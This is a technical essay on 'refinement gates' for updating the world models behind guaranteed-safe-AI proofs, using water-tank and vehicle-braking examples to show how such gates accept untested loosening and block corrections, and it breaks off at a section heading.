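# Refinement gates that block correction of a mistaken world model

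## What is a refinement gate, and why would a designer want one?

A refinement gate is a rule for changing the mathematical model of the world on which an AI system's safety proofs depend. A new model can replace the old one only if it comes with a proof that it preserves what designers proved under the old one. The idea belongs to a branch of AI safety research that tries to prove a system will stay within agreed bounds, whereas most current practice only tests whether it does. No general-purpose AI system appears to use such a gate, but most of the parts exist or are in development. Software engineers have proved refinements for decades, and a publicly funded British research programme is building several of the other parts.

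### Proofs about a model

The term "guaranteed safe AI", in use since 2024, refers to a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a computer-checkable proof, called a certificate, that the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) meets the specification in the world model.

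In *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) explains why tests alone seem too weak. An evaluation tests an AI model on a finite set of questions and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. Finding no problems in that set is poor evidence about other questions. A proof, however, can cover infinitely many starting conditions at once. One sample specification in the thesis requires the chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing to be below 1 in 10,000.

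The proof covers only the model, so if the model omits something that happens in reality, people can get hurt even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the models because certification treats them as the ground truth about what might occur. One audit is not enough, as Zou (2026) shows in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* with the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers validated under particular weather and sensing assumptions. Once on the road, the vehicle has to keep checking whether those assumptions still hold.

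### A tank, a pump and a certificate

Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a water tank. The world model tracks the water level in whole units, starting from an empty tank. In the model, the level rises by 1 or 2 in each step that the pump runs, and stays the same or falls by 1 in each step that it is idle. The safety specification requires that the level never exceed 10. The policy runs the pump whenever the level is 8 or lower and leaves it idle otherwise.

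A behaviour is one possible sequence of states and actions. In one behaviour of this model, the level rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then the pump goes idle and the level drops to 9. The model allows infinitely many others, because a running pump can add either one unit or two.

The certificate is still short. If the level is 8 or lower, one step adds at most 2, so the level ends at 10 or below. If the level is 9 or 10, the pump is idle and the level cannot rise. So no step can raise the level from 10 or below to above 10, and since the tank starts empty, no behaviour of any length overflows it.

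Now suppose engineers measure the pump, conclude that it only ever adds one unit per step, and write a new model to match. The old model already allowed every behaviour that the new one allows, along with others. This is what it means for the new model to refine the old one, so nobody has to redo the overflow proof.

Let M(π) be the set of behaviours that model M allows under policy π, and let S be the set of acceptable behaviours. A certificate for π is a checkable proof that M(π) ⊆ S. A new model M′ refines M if M′(π) ⊆ M(π) for every policy π. The mathematical case for the gate is that if M′ refines M and π has a certificate under M, then M′(π) ⊆ M(π) ⊆ S, so π is safe in M′ too.

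The same reasoning extends to probabilistic models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, asks for descriptions that each define a class of probabilistic models, with the chance of harm bounded for every model in the class. If a new description covers only a subset of that class, the bound still holds for every model in the subset.

### From programs to world models

Refinement began as a way of writing programs. In stepwise development, a programmer starts with an abstract specification that leaves many choices open and makes it more concrete step by step, until the result can run on a machine. Each version may do only what the previous version allowed. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that one specification implements another if the second allows every externally visible behaviour that the first allows. This is useful because,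 as *Flexible Refinement Proofs in Separation Logic* (2021) states, any safety property proved of the abstract model also holds for the implementation.

The method works on real software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C refines an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. A security property proved of the specification then also holds of the source code, provided the property fits the logic they use. Their proof stops at the source code and explicitly assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct.

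To apply this to world models, we treat the old world model as the abstract specification and the new one as the program. The algebra is the same, but a violation means something different. A program that does something its specification forbids is wrong, and the programmer can fix it, whereas if a pump does something the world model forbids, the model is wrong, and no proof can change how the pump behaves. Much of the trouble with refinement gates starts with this difference.

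Comparing old and new models is harder in practice because real updates change the vocabulary. A new tank model might use litres where the old one used units, or add the water temperature. Someone must specify which new states correspond to which old states before checking whether the new behaviours are among the old ones. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register whose value is the integer −3 in one specification and the bits 1111100 in another. The two values can't be compared without a rule for reading bits as integers.

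Abadi and Lamport's main tool is a refinement mapping, a function that sends each state of the concrete system to a state of the abstract one, so that every concrete step matches either an abstract step or no change. This lets the prover check single steps instead of reasoning about endless sequences. Such a function does not always exist, even where refinement holds. They showed that, under three technical conditions, adding auxiliary variables to the concrete system is enough to make one exist. Some of these variables record the past, and others anticipate later choices.

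Somebody must check the correspondence between the old and new models as well as the proof. If the new model's "overflowing" maps to the old model's "full", the gate can accept a dangerous change as a refinement.

### Two forms of the gate

A designer could build the gate in two ways. The inclusion form requires the new model to refine the whole old model, so that M′(π) ⊆ M(π) for every policy π, whether or not anyone has certified that policy. The theorem form keeps a list of theorems proved under the old model and requires only a proof that each still holds under the new one.

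The two forms can treat a leak in the tank differently. Suppose the engineers find that an idle tank can lose 2 units in a step, where the old model allowed a loss of at most 1. The inclusion form rejects the new model because it contains behaviours that the old one lacked. Under the theorem form, the result depends on the list of theorems, so whoever keeps the list decides how strict the gate is. If the only theorem is that the level never exceeds 10, it still holds, because a leak cannot make a tank overflow, and the gate accepts the new model once someone proves the theorem again. If the list also contains the theorem that the level never falls by more than 1 in a step, the gate rejects the new model.

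Inclusion preserves only theorems about all behaviours, and which of those it preserves depends on how a behaviour is defined. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) distinguishes safety properties ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Ordinary inclusion of traces, the formal term for behaviours, preserves safety properties. Preserving liveness properties requires comparing only the traces that meet the system's conditions for making progress. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (2011) gives the extreme case of a system in which no operation can ever take place, which is an acceptable trace refinement. A tank model in which nothing ever moves would pass an inclusion gate built on ordinary traces, and every policy would be safe in it.

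Claims that something remains possible also need separate care. *Event Systems and Access Control*, by Méry and Merz, illustrates this with a bank's loan system. Standard results ensure that refinement preserves a prohibition, such as a ban on high-risk loans. But refinement can remove a client's option to make extra repayments, so Méry and Merz have to add conditions to protect that right.

### The case for a gate

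The most familiar reason to want a refinement gate is to save proof effort. Suppose an operator has four hundred certified policies and one world model. Without a gate, each edit to the model puts all four hundred certificates in doubt, whereas with the inclusion form, a single proof about the old and new models keeps them all valid. Engineers of physical systems already want to save this effort. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), designers working with models that combine computer control and physical motion have to analyse systems for safety repeatedly, often with similar but different arguments. The paper proposes proving a refinement once, in a form that does not depend on the particular system or property, and then reusing it.

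*Event-B Agent* (2026) saves proof work in the same way for formal models that language models write. The agent establishes properties in a simple abstract model, where proofs are easier, and carries them into more detailed models by proving that each step is a refinement. Each model keeps the requirements of the one before it and adds its own. Because refinement is transitive, a certificate issued under version 1 still holds under version 50 if every version refines the one before. How much this helps depends on how much work a new proof takes.

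A gate also makes it harder to change the model without anyone noticing. An edit can undo a guarantee while leaving its certificate on file. For example, if someone changes a pump rate deep inside a long patch, the existing certificates no longer match the model in use. Dalrymple's 2024 design relied on human auditing and code review of every patch. That is sensible, but a reviewer has to notice the changed number, and reviewers will notice less as AI systems draft more of the patches. An inclusion gate uses a proof checker to ensure that the old model, which people had already examined, allows every behaviour in the new one. This protection works in only one direction, because a patch that deletes behaviours can pass, and deletion can only add to the set of policies that count as certified.

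The argument for a gate that seems most underrated is that a change to the model can alter what stakeholders agreed to without changing the wording of the specification. ARIA wants many stakeholders to set safety specifications through collective deliberation and to keep adjusting them as needs shift. The meaning of those specifications depends partly on the model, since, as Dalrymple notes, a term such as "harmed" can be written in the same language as the model's dynamics.

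A regulator or local community may have accepted a system because of certain guarantees. A gate lets the designer promise them, in terms that are easy to state, that changes to the model will not cause those guarantees to lapse. Without a promise like this, each new version of the model is a reason to reopen the whole agreement, which is hardest for the parties with the fewest experts.

### The nearest current design

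ARIA's programme has been assembling parts that a gate would need. In its 2024 call, ARIA asks for a language for stating and verifying "behavioural containment" between models, which is close to refinement. It also asks for version control in which a small change to a component requires only small changes to the proof certificates. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a later call, adds software to store and track successive versions of world models and specifications, and tools for updating both when counterexamples are found.

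The programme's current thesis is version 2.0, from May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shared store of models, specifications and proofs that can make a write conditional on an accompanying proof. Checking is incremental, so adding a fact does not require rechecking the whole store. When two people's edits conflict, the store identifies the constraint that the combined edits violate. It keeps certificates next to the world models they certify.

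Such a store would have a refinement gate in the inclusion form if every edit to a world model had to carry a proof that the new version refines the old. The thesis does not prescribe that rule or any other refinement gate on world models. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since it calls for workflows that let teams of humans and AI systems update their models and guarantees as they learn more.

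Ammann cautions that the theorems in the store are true only relative to the proof checker and its axioms. A world model enters a proof as a set of assumptions, so the theorem that the tank never overflows would also depend on what the model assumes about pumps. As machines do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

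As a further defence, the thesis proposes comparing observations with the model while the system runs. If a sensor showed the tank gaining 3 units in one step, the monitor would flag the reading as an anomaly, because the model allows a gain of at most 2. The thesis does not give a procedure for using the anomaly to change the model.

A refinement gate protects what designers have proved about the old model, even if those results are false of the real world.

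## Which changes to a world model does the gate accept and which does it reject?

The gate compares a proposed model with the old one, not with the world. It accepts or rejects a change based on whether the change adds or removes behaviours, and either kind of change can be right or wrong. A vehicle that brakes less well than its engineers thought illustrates most of the consequences.

### A correction the gate rejects

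An autonomous vehicle drives at 12 m/s. In its world model, the brakes always slow it by at least 6 m/s². A vehicle that slows at a constant rate B from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it covers v²/(2B) metres. In the model, the vehicle therefore stops within 12 m. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses the same formula for a car that must stop before a fixed point, allowing the car to accelerate only while the point is more than v²/(2B) metres ahead.

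The safety specification is that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle. We consider only policies that differ in how far from an obstacle they start to brake. A policy with a braking point of 15 m brakes fully once an obstacle is 15 m ahead. If we ignore reaction time and count a stop right at the obstacle as safe, the safe policies in this model are those with a braking point of 12 m or more.

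Engineers then test the vehicle on a wet floor and measure braking of only 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 18 m. They propose a new model in which the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 4 m/s². The new model keeps every behaviour of the old one and adds the stops with braking between 4 and 6 m/s². This corrects the model to fit the evidence better, but it also widens the model, so the inclusion form of the gate rejects the change.

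The theorem form also rejects the corrected model if "the vehicle stops within 12 m" is on the list. If the list has only "the vehicle stops within 20 m", the gate accepts the corrected model once someone proves that theorem again. But a realistic list would also contain guarantees for individual policies. The policy that brakes at 15 m has a valid certificate under the old model, but on the wet floor it hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. "Braking at 15 m avoids the obstacle" is no longer provable in the corrected model, so the gate keeps the old one. The theorem form accepts a correction only if none of the listed guarantees depended on the mistake, so it rejects corrections when they are most needed.

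Mistakes of this sort are easy to make. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many reasons a vehicle may brake less well than its designers assumed, including overheated or worn brakes, water splashed from a puddle, cold tyres, a downhill slope and ice. A tight curve also leaves the tyres less grip for stopping.

### An unsupported change the gate accepts

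Suppose someone proposes, without any tests, that the brakes always slow the vehicle by at least 8 m/s². The stopping distance in the model falls to 9 m. Every stop at 8 m/s² or more is also a stop at 6 m/s² or more, so the new model refines the old one and the inclusion form accepts it. The theorem form also accepts it, since a vehicle that stops within 9 m also stops within 12 m.

A policy with a braking point of 10 m had no certificate under the old model but can get one under the new model. On the wet floor, that policy hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the refinement proof and the new certificate are both correct. The only error is the value 8 in the new model, which neither proof verifies.

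The same move is a legitimate technique in synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from its specification. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) starts from specifications that no controller can meet because the environment is too unrestricted, and computes an extra assumption about the environment under which some controller can meet them. The method looks for an assumption that is as weak as possible, although there isn't always a unique weakest one. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that the resulting system meets its guarantee whenever the environment satisfies the assumption, but has no guarantee when the environment violates it. In synthesis the designer can see that the assumption made the problem solvable, but this isn't visible when a gate records only "refinement proved".

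There is also a steady incentive to propose numbers like 8. Koopman and colleagues examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with provable guarantees that Intel and Mobileye used in their test fleet. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front, using a formula with a v²/2B term for the follower's own braking. They calculate this distance for two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and a leader that can brake at up to 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²). If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more, it needs 40.5 m. If it is sure of only 0.4 g, it needs 70.3 m, and at 0.05 g, on ice, it needs 695.3 m. They point out that other road users are unlikely to tolerate a gap of a kilometre on a warm summer day.

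They divide the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safety within each region using that region's own worst case, rather than assuming good brakes everywhere. The vehicle may still have picked the wrong region. Assuming braking at 8 m/s² may be reasonable on a floor that someone has checked is dry, but the gate would accept the assumption with or without the check.

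### Why refinement never withdraws a certificate

The braking example is an instance of a general rule. No published source appears to state this rule for gates on world models, so the statement and short proof here are original.

Keep the safety specification S fixed, and let C(M) be the set of policies π that are safe in model M, meaning that M(π) ⊆ S. For simplicity, assume that anyone who wants to certify a safe policy can find the proof. Then:

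- If M′ refines M, then C(M) ⊆ C(M′). Refinement can only enlarge the set of certified policies.
- If M′ widens M, then C(M′) ⊆ C(M). Widening can only shrink it.

If M′ refines M, then M′(π) ⊆ M(π) ⊆ S for every policy π in C(M), which proves the first claim, as in the mathematical case for the gate. If M′ widens M, then M refines M′, and the same argument with the models swapped proves the other claim.

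A refinement does not always certify more policies. If engineers establish that the brakes never exceed 9 m/s², adding that limit to the model is a refinement, but the worst stop is still 12 m and the same policies stay certified. Similarly, adding the leak to the water tank model was a widening, but the overflow policy stayed certified.

The inclusion form therefore accepts loosening and blocks new hazards, since a new hazard is an unacceptable behaviour that the old model lacked. This is awkward for a safety mechanism, because unwarranted loosening is dangerous, whereas an imaginary hazard usually only makes the system too cautious.

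Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) already published the central step of the proof in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*. They represent errors in a model of the environment as transitions (possible steps from one state to another) that the real environment has and the model lacks. They point out that deleting transitions from the environment cannot make a safe system violate a safety property, so only additions matter for their purposes.

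Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. In the model, a nurse chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the message that the beam is ready and then fires. If the nurse follows that sequence, a standard model checker confirms that a part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray. The machine also remains safe under some departures from the sequence, such as repeated presses of "enter". But it tolerates strictly fewer departures than a related machine, the Therac-20, and comparing the two exposes a critical software bug in the Therac-25. Adding the missing keystrokes to the nurse's part of the model would widen it, so an inclusion gate would reject the edit.

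### Splitting a change into widening and refining

Many real updates both add and remove behaviours. Suppose the vehicle can tell a wet floor from a dry one, makes one stop per run, and may use a different braking point on each surface. The old model assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² on both surfaces. The new model assumes at least 4 m/s² on wet floors, which the tests support, and at least 8 m/s² on dry floors, which nobody has tested. Neither model refines the other, so the inclusion form rejects the whole update.

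Any such change can be split in two. Let U be the union of the models, which allows a behaviour if either M or M′ allows it, so that U(π) = M(π) ∪ M′(π). Going from M to U is a widening, and going from U to M′ is a refinement. By the result above, widening cannot add a certified policy, so only the step from U to M′ can loosen. (The split is again an original derivation.)

The policies that are safe in the union are exactly those that are safe in both models, or C(U) = C(M) ∩ C(M′). This is because M(π) ∪ M′(π) lies inside S exactly when M(π) and M′(π) both do. The vehicle's figures look like this:

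| Model | Braking point needed on dry floors | Braking point needed on wet floors |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 m | 12 m |
| Union | 12 m | 18 m |
| New model | 9 m | 18 m |

Widening to the union raises the wet figure from 12 to 18 m, and refining to the new model lowers the dry figure from 12 to 9 m. Tests support the widening, but the refinement still needs them. If offered the two steps separately, an inclusion gate would wrongly reject the widening and, if the union were already in place, wrongly accept the untested refinement.

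Safety proofs can be divided in the same way. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* says that refinement cannot directly justify changes that add behaviours to a safe system. It proposes, as future work, isolating the new behaviours and proving safety for those alone. If a policy π already has a certificate under M, moving to the union of M and M′ requires a proof only for the behaviours in M′(π) that are not in M(π). For a vehicle with a braking point of 20 m, only the stops with decelerations between 4 and 6 m/s² need to be checked.

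*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a learning system based on a similar principle. The system starts with a set of candidate models and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. When an observation contradicts a candidate, the system drops it, which relaxes the constraint on later actions. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the method avoided every safety violation and had 204 fewer crashes over 1,000 training episodes than an earlier method. Its safety theorem assumes that one of the candidates is accurate. The system removes a model only when evidence contradicts it, whereas a refinement gate lets people remove behaviours for any reason or none. The union might therefore also serve as an interim model while people look for evidence.

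Engineers usually write models as rules for single steps, and merging two sets of these rules can allow behaviours that neither model allows. Suppose that the front brake may fail in the old model, the rear brake may fail in the new model, and the vehicle stops safely with either one working. In the exact union, each behaviour comes entirely from one model or the other, so every policy that is safe in both models is safe in the union. In the merged model, the front brake can fail in one step and the rear brake in the next. The merged model still contains every behaviour of both, so it can take the place of U in the split, but it may certify fewer policies than the exact union. Someone who wants to keep as many certificates as possible has to rule out these mixed behaviours.

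### Which properties refinement preserves

The direction result applies to specifications that hold exactly when every behaviour, checked separately, is acceptable. The following examples show how other kinds of statement differ.

| Kind of statement | Example | Survives refinement? | Survives widening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All behaviours are acceptable | The vehicle always stops within 12 m | Yes | Not always |
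| Some behaviour reaches a goal | The vehicle can stop within 7 m | Not always | Yes |
| Every pair of behaviours is related in some way | Any two stopping distances from 12 m/s differ by at most 12 m | Yes | Not always |
| A statement about the whole set of behaviours | The average stopping distance is at most 10 m | Not always | Not always |

Claims that something always holds carry over from a model to its refinements, but claims that something can be reached carry over only from a refinement to the wider model. The old braking model sets no upper limit on braking, so it allows a stop within 7 m. If engineers add the limit of 9 m/s², the shortest possible stop is 8 m, so the claim that a 7 m stop is possible fails even though the change is a refinement. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* has rules for transferring results in both directions, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness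 for Differential Equations* (2020) gives the same implication for claims that something can be reached.

This can matter for safety, for example if the guarantee is that an operator can always switch the vehicle off. A refinement can delete the behaviour in which the switch works. If the guarantee is on the list, the theorem form rejects that refinement while the inclusion form accepts it, so the theorem form is sometimes stricter.

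Properties that compare several behaviours are called hyperproperties. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives the example of a limit on mean response time over all executions, and notes that hyperproperties can also require that if some behaviours are possible, certain others are possible too. Refinement can break both kinds because it removes behaviours. Deleting short stops raises the average, and deleting one of two behaviours that must occur together leaves the other without its partner. Refinement cannot break a hyperproperty that is subset-closed, meaning that whenever a set of behaviours satisfies it, so does every subset. The pairwise comparison in the table is subset-closed. The direction result holds for all subset-closed properties, with the same proof.

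A gate that has to preserve every hyperproperty needs a stricter notion of refinement, such as strong observational refinement. Forward simulation, a common way to prove refinement, matches each step of the new system with steps of the old. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method does not preserve all hyperproperties when behaviours can run forever, and that adding a condition about progress fixes this.

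### Probabilities

A gate that compares sets of behaviours can miss a change in how often they occur. Suppose the model already includes wet floors but assigns them a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 per stop, and the specification requires the probability of a collision to be below 1 in 10,000. A policy that always brakes at 15 m meets the specification because it collides only on wet floors. If records then show that 1 stop in 50 is on a wet floor, the policy's certificate is no longer valid. The corrected model allows exactly the same behaviours as before, so a gate that compares only behaviours would accept the correction, but it would also accept the reverse change.

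The remedy is to compare sets of probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a framework in which the model is a set of plausible transition probabilities and a policy's score is its worst result over that set. Removing probabilities from the set can never make the worst result worse, so the direction result holds again if "refinement" means a smaller set. Raising the upper limit for wet floors from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 50 now widens the set.

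How the set treats time also affects which policies are safe. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's), the best policy that never learns is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4. If the agent instead tosses a coin once, sees which state it reaches and then sticks with the better action, it is guaranteed about 4.3.

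That guarantee depends on the actions keeping their meanings. If the model also allowed the meanings to swap after the first round, the learning policy's worst-case return would drop to 0.45. Merging two fixed models into one that can switch between them would create the same kind of mixture as with the two brakes, and would penalise exactly those policies that learn from experience.

A more detailed probabilistic model is not always a refinement either. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) replaces exact random delays with intervals and gives a counterexample in which the error does not shrink steadily as the intervals narrow. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the error would shrink steadily if each new version kept all the old interval boundaries and added new ones. Until this is proved, a gate for such models would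 have to check the inclusion directly rather than infer it from the narrower intervals.

### New words, and words that change their meaning

A better braking model might add a variable for how wet the floor is. Somebody then has to translate between the old and new states before comparing the models, as with a tank model that adds the water temperature. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Furia and colleagues, 2010) describes what this translation involves in ASTRAL, a specification language for real-time systems. The designer has to map every type, constant, variable and transition of the upper level to something in the lower level, and then prove that the mapped transitions have the right conditions, effects and durations.

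In ASTRAL's basic mechanism, the lower level can introduce new variables but not new transitions, because each of its transitions must help implement one that already existed. A gate with the same rule could accept a variable for wetness, but it would have to reject a new event, such as a pipe bursting and flooding the floor, unless someone could present it as a version of an event in the old model.

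Adding a variable can break a model even if nothing else uses that variable. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* describes a snippet that checks that a fresh variable equals 0, aborts the run if it does not, and otherwise sets the variable to 1. The snippet has no effect on the rest of the program if it runs once, but inside a loop it aborts every run at the second pass. If the braking model contained such a snippet, the modelled vehicle would never make a second stop, and any claim about second stops could be proved vacuously. An inclusion gate that ignored the extra variable would accept the snippet, because it only removes behaviours.

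The direction result also assumes that S stays fixed, which fails if the specification uses a term, such as "harm", whose meaning depends on the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) would let such terms depend even on unobserved or counterfactual facts. Suppose the specification forbids the vehicle to be "dangerously close" to a person, defined as closer than its worst stopping distance. Changing the assumed braking from 6 to 8 m/s² then removes behaviours from the model, but it also shrinks the danger zone at 12 m/s from 12 m to 9 m, so the specification becomes easier to meet although its wording is the same.

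A borrowed term can also reverse the usual direction. Suppose the vehicle may nudge a worker out of the way of an unstable crate, and a bruise counts as harm only if the worker would certainly have been unhurt without the vehicle. In the old model the crate might fall, so the bruise does not count as harm. If a refined model rules out the fall, the bruise becomes harm and the policy loses its certificate, even though the new model has no new behaviours. To keep the direction result, a designer has to write down what the terms mean under the old model and use those meanings for both models when comparing them.

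### Covering reality

Because a proof holds only for the model, Dalrymple and colleagues include a requirement for the model in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. The model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively, allowing too many possibilities rather than too few. For people and other complex systems, they suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

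Let R(π) be the set of behaviours that can really occur under policy π. The model covers reality if R(π) ⊆ M(π) for every policy. In that case, a certificate, M(π) ⊆ S, implies that the policy is safe in the real world. The gate instead checks that M′(π) ⊆ M(π). This limits what the new model may contain, whereas coverage requires it to contain at least R(π).

Dalrymple and colleagues also estimate how much a gap in coverage weakens a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy proved safe for those n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. A refinement can never reduce the chance that reality falls outside the model, and it may increase it. Going from 6 to 8 m/s² adds every stop between those values to the cases the model doesn't cover.

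Engineers can in principle prove coverage if they have a more detailed model that they trust. One of the highest levels on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, which roughly means that the model allows whatever the physics allows. This is also an inclusion proof, but it compares the new model with physics, while the gate compares the new model with the previous one. Engineers rarely have a trusted model of wet floors or tired nurses, so they have to rely on observation. Observation can disprove coverage, as a single stop at 4 m/s² does for the old model, but no number of good stops can prove it.

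A new model can pass the gate's refinement check and also meet a separate coverage requirement only if the old model already covered reality, because the two conditions together require R(π) ⊆ M′(π) ⊆ M(π) for every policy π. If the old model has an omission error, the gate rejects every model that fixes it.

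## Why can new evidence fail to overturn a mistaken model?

A refinement gate's rejection of a correction matters because engineers can't reverse it by collecting more evidence. The gate compares models with other models or with theorems, so observing a thousand weak stops on a wet floor instead of one doesn't change the result.

### How an omission becomes permanent

Let M₀ be the first world model and M₁, M₂, … the later versions that the inclusion form accepts. Each version refines the one before it, so M₀(π) ⊇ M₁(π) ⊇ M₂(π) ⊇ … for every policy π. Any behaviour missing from M₀(π) is therefore missing from every later version. The first model has to include everything that can really happen, even though engineers wrote it when they knew least about the system.

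Errors that enter later are just as permanent. Suppose the gate accepts the untested figure of 8 m/s² and the next day the engineers want to revert it, as software teams routinely do with a bad change. Restoring the previous version would widen the model by adding back the stops between 6 and 8 m/s², so the inclusion gate rejects that version too.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) reserves the highest of its three levels of world modelling for systems that revise their own models when predictions fail. If an inclusion gate restricted its revisions, such a system could only delete behaviours from its model. It could not correct a false prediction that something was impossible, because that would require adding a behaviour.

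The theorem form is less strict. Engineers can add any behaviour that satisfies every listed theorem, and they can return to an earlier model if the list has not grown since. But the gate still blocks correction when a witness violates a theorem. Let T be the set of behaviours that satisfy a theorem about policy π, and let w be a recorded behaviour under π that lies outside T. Any model that allows w has M′(π) ⊄ T, so the theorem is false in that model and nobody can prove it there. If "the vehicle stops within 12 m" is on the list and one stop of 18 m is on record, the gate rejects every consistent model that allows the recorded stop.

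### A contradiction proves everything

Engineers who can't remove an old axiom might try adding the new observation alongside it. Suppose the old axioms imply that every full stop from 12 m/s ends within 12 m, and the engineers add a record that Tuesday's full stop from 12 m/s took 18 m. The axioms now imply both that Tuesday's stop ended within 12 m and that it didn't.

If A is both true and false, any claim Q follows in two steps. Since A is true, "A or Q" is true. Since A is also false, Q must be true. For example, Q could be "a vehicle that starts to brake 1 m from an obstacle never hits it". A proof checker would accept this proof because each step is valid, but it would also accept a proof that the same vehicle hits every obstacle.

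Such a proof is vacuous because no behaviour satisfies contradictory axioms, so M′(π) is empty and lies inside S for every policy. The empty set also lies inside M(π), so the inclusion form accepts the contradictory model as a refinement of the old one. The theorem form accepts it too, since every theorem on the list still has a proof. Both forms would therefore reject the accurate braking model and accept a contradictory one in which every policy is safe.

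Whether engineers can recover from an inconsistent world model depends on what they have stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that an inconsistent set of beliefs that contains all its own logical consequences must contain every sentence in the language. Anyone who keeps only that set can no longer tell what the earlier beliefs were. A belief base, which lists the basic beliefs without everything that follows from them, can be inconsistent in many ways, so engineers can still find and remove the offending item. A store of world models should therefore keep the axioms, and preferably a note of where each came from.

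Requiring every new model to allow at least one behaviour catches a total contradiction but can miss a local one. Suppose one axiom sets braking on wet floors at 6 m/s² or more, and another, taken from the tests, sets it at 4 m/s² or less. Runs on dry floors satisfy both axioms, so the model meets the requirement. But it contains no stops on wet floors, so every claim about such stops is vacuously true.

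A better check would replay the recorded observations and confirm that the model allows each one. This would catch both contradictions above. But if a recorded behaviour violates a listed theorem, no model can both pass the replay and have a valid proof of that theorem.

### When the proof, the policy or the property fails

A false assumption can undermine a guarantee in three ways, and the engineers' next step depends on which has happened. As before, R(π) is the set of behaviours that can really occur under policy π. T is now the property the engineers want to guarantee.

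Sometimes new evidence invalidates the proof of a guarantee but not the guarantee itself. Suppose a vehicle starts braking 20 m from an obstacle, and its certificate assumes that it stops within 12 m. On the wet floor it takes 18 m, so it still avoids the obstacle. R(π) ⊆ T remains true and only needs a new proof from the weaker assumption. The theorem form accepts the corrected model with this new proof if the list includes the guarantee about the obstacle but not the intermediate claim about 12 m. If the list included every lemma, the gate would reject the correction for no benefit.

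In other cases the policy fails (R(π) ⊄ T) but a different one would work (R(π′) ⊆ T for some other policy π′). On the wet floor, a braking point of 15 m is too short but 18 m is enough. If the list names the 15 m policy, the gate must reject the correction. If the list instead contains "the policy in use avoids the obstacle", engineers can submit a new model, policy and certificate together, and the gate can accept all three.

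The property may also be false of the world, so that R(π) ⊄ T for every policy π. No controller can improve the tyres' grip, so "full braking from 12 m/s stops the vehicle within 12 m" is false on the wet floor. Safety claims can fail this way too. Suppose the old model assumed that forklift drivers always keep clear, and the list contains the theorem that nothing ever strikes the vehicle. Then a forklift backs into the vehicle while it is standing still. If a forklift can reach the vehicle wherever it waits, no policy can make the theorem true.

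If the property is false for every policy, the theorem is false in every model that covers reality, so the theorem form must reject all such models. Rejection is avoidable in the other two situations, where the proof or the policy has failed, because a better choice of theorems would have allowed the correction. The inclusion form rejects the correction in all three situations because the correction always widens the model.

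Engineers can't always tell these situations apart, because they never observe the whole of R(π). A new proof in a model they trust shows that only the old proof had failed. A recorded collision shows that the policy failed, but not whether another policy would have done better. An overcautious model can also make a safe policy look unsafe. If engineers respond to the wet-floor tests by assuming braking of only 3 m/s², the modeled stopping distance becomes 24 m and the 20 m policy loses its certificate, even though it is safe on the actual floor.

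None of this evidence counts against the safety specification. A collision refutes the claim that a particular vehicle obeys the rule against hitting people, not the rule itself. That claim depends on assumptions about tyres, floors and drivers. It is a mistake for a gate to protect such claims as firmly as the rule, because people cannot settle facts about tyres by agreement.

### Expansion without revision

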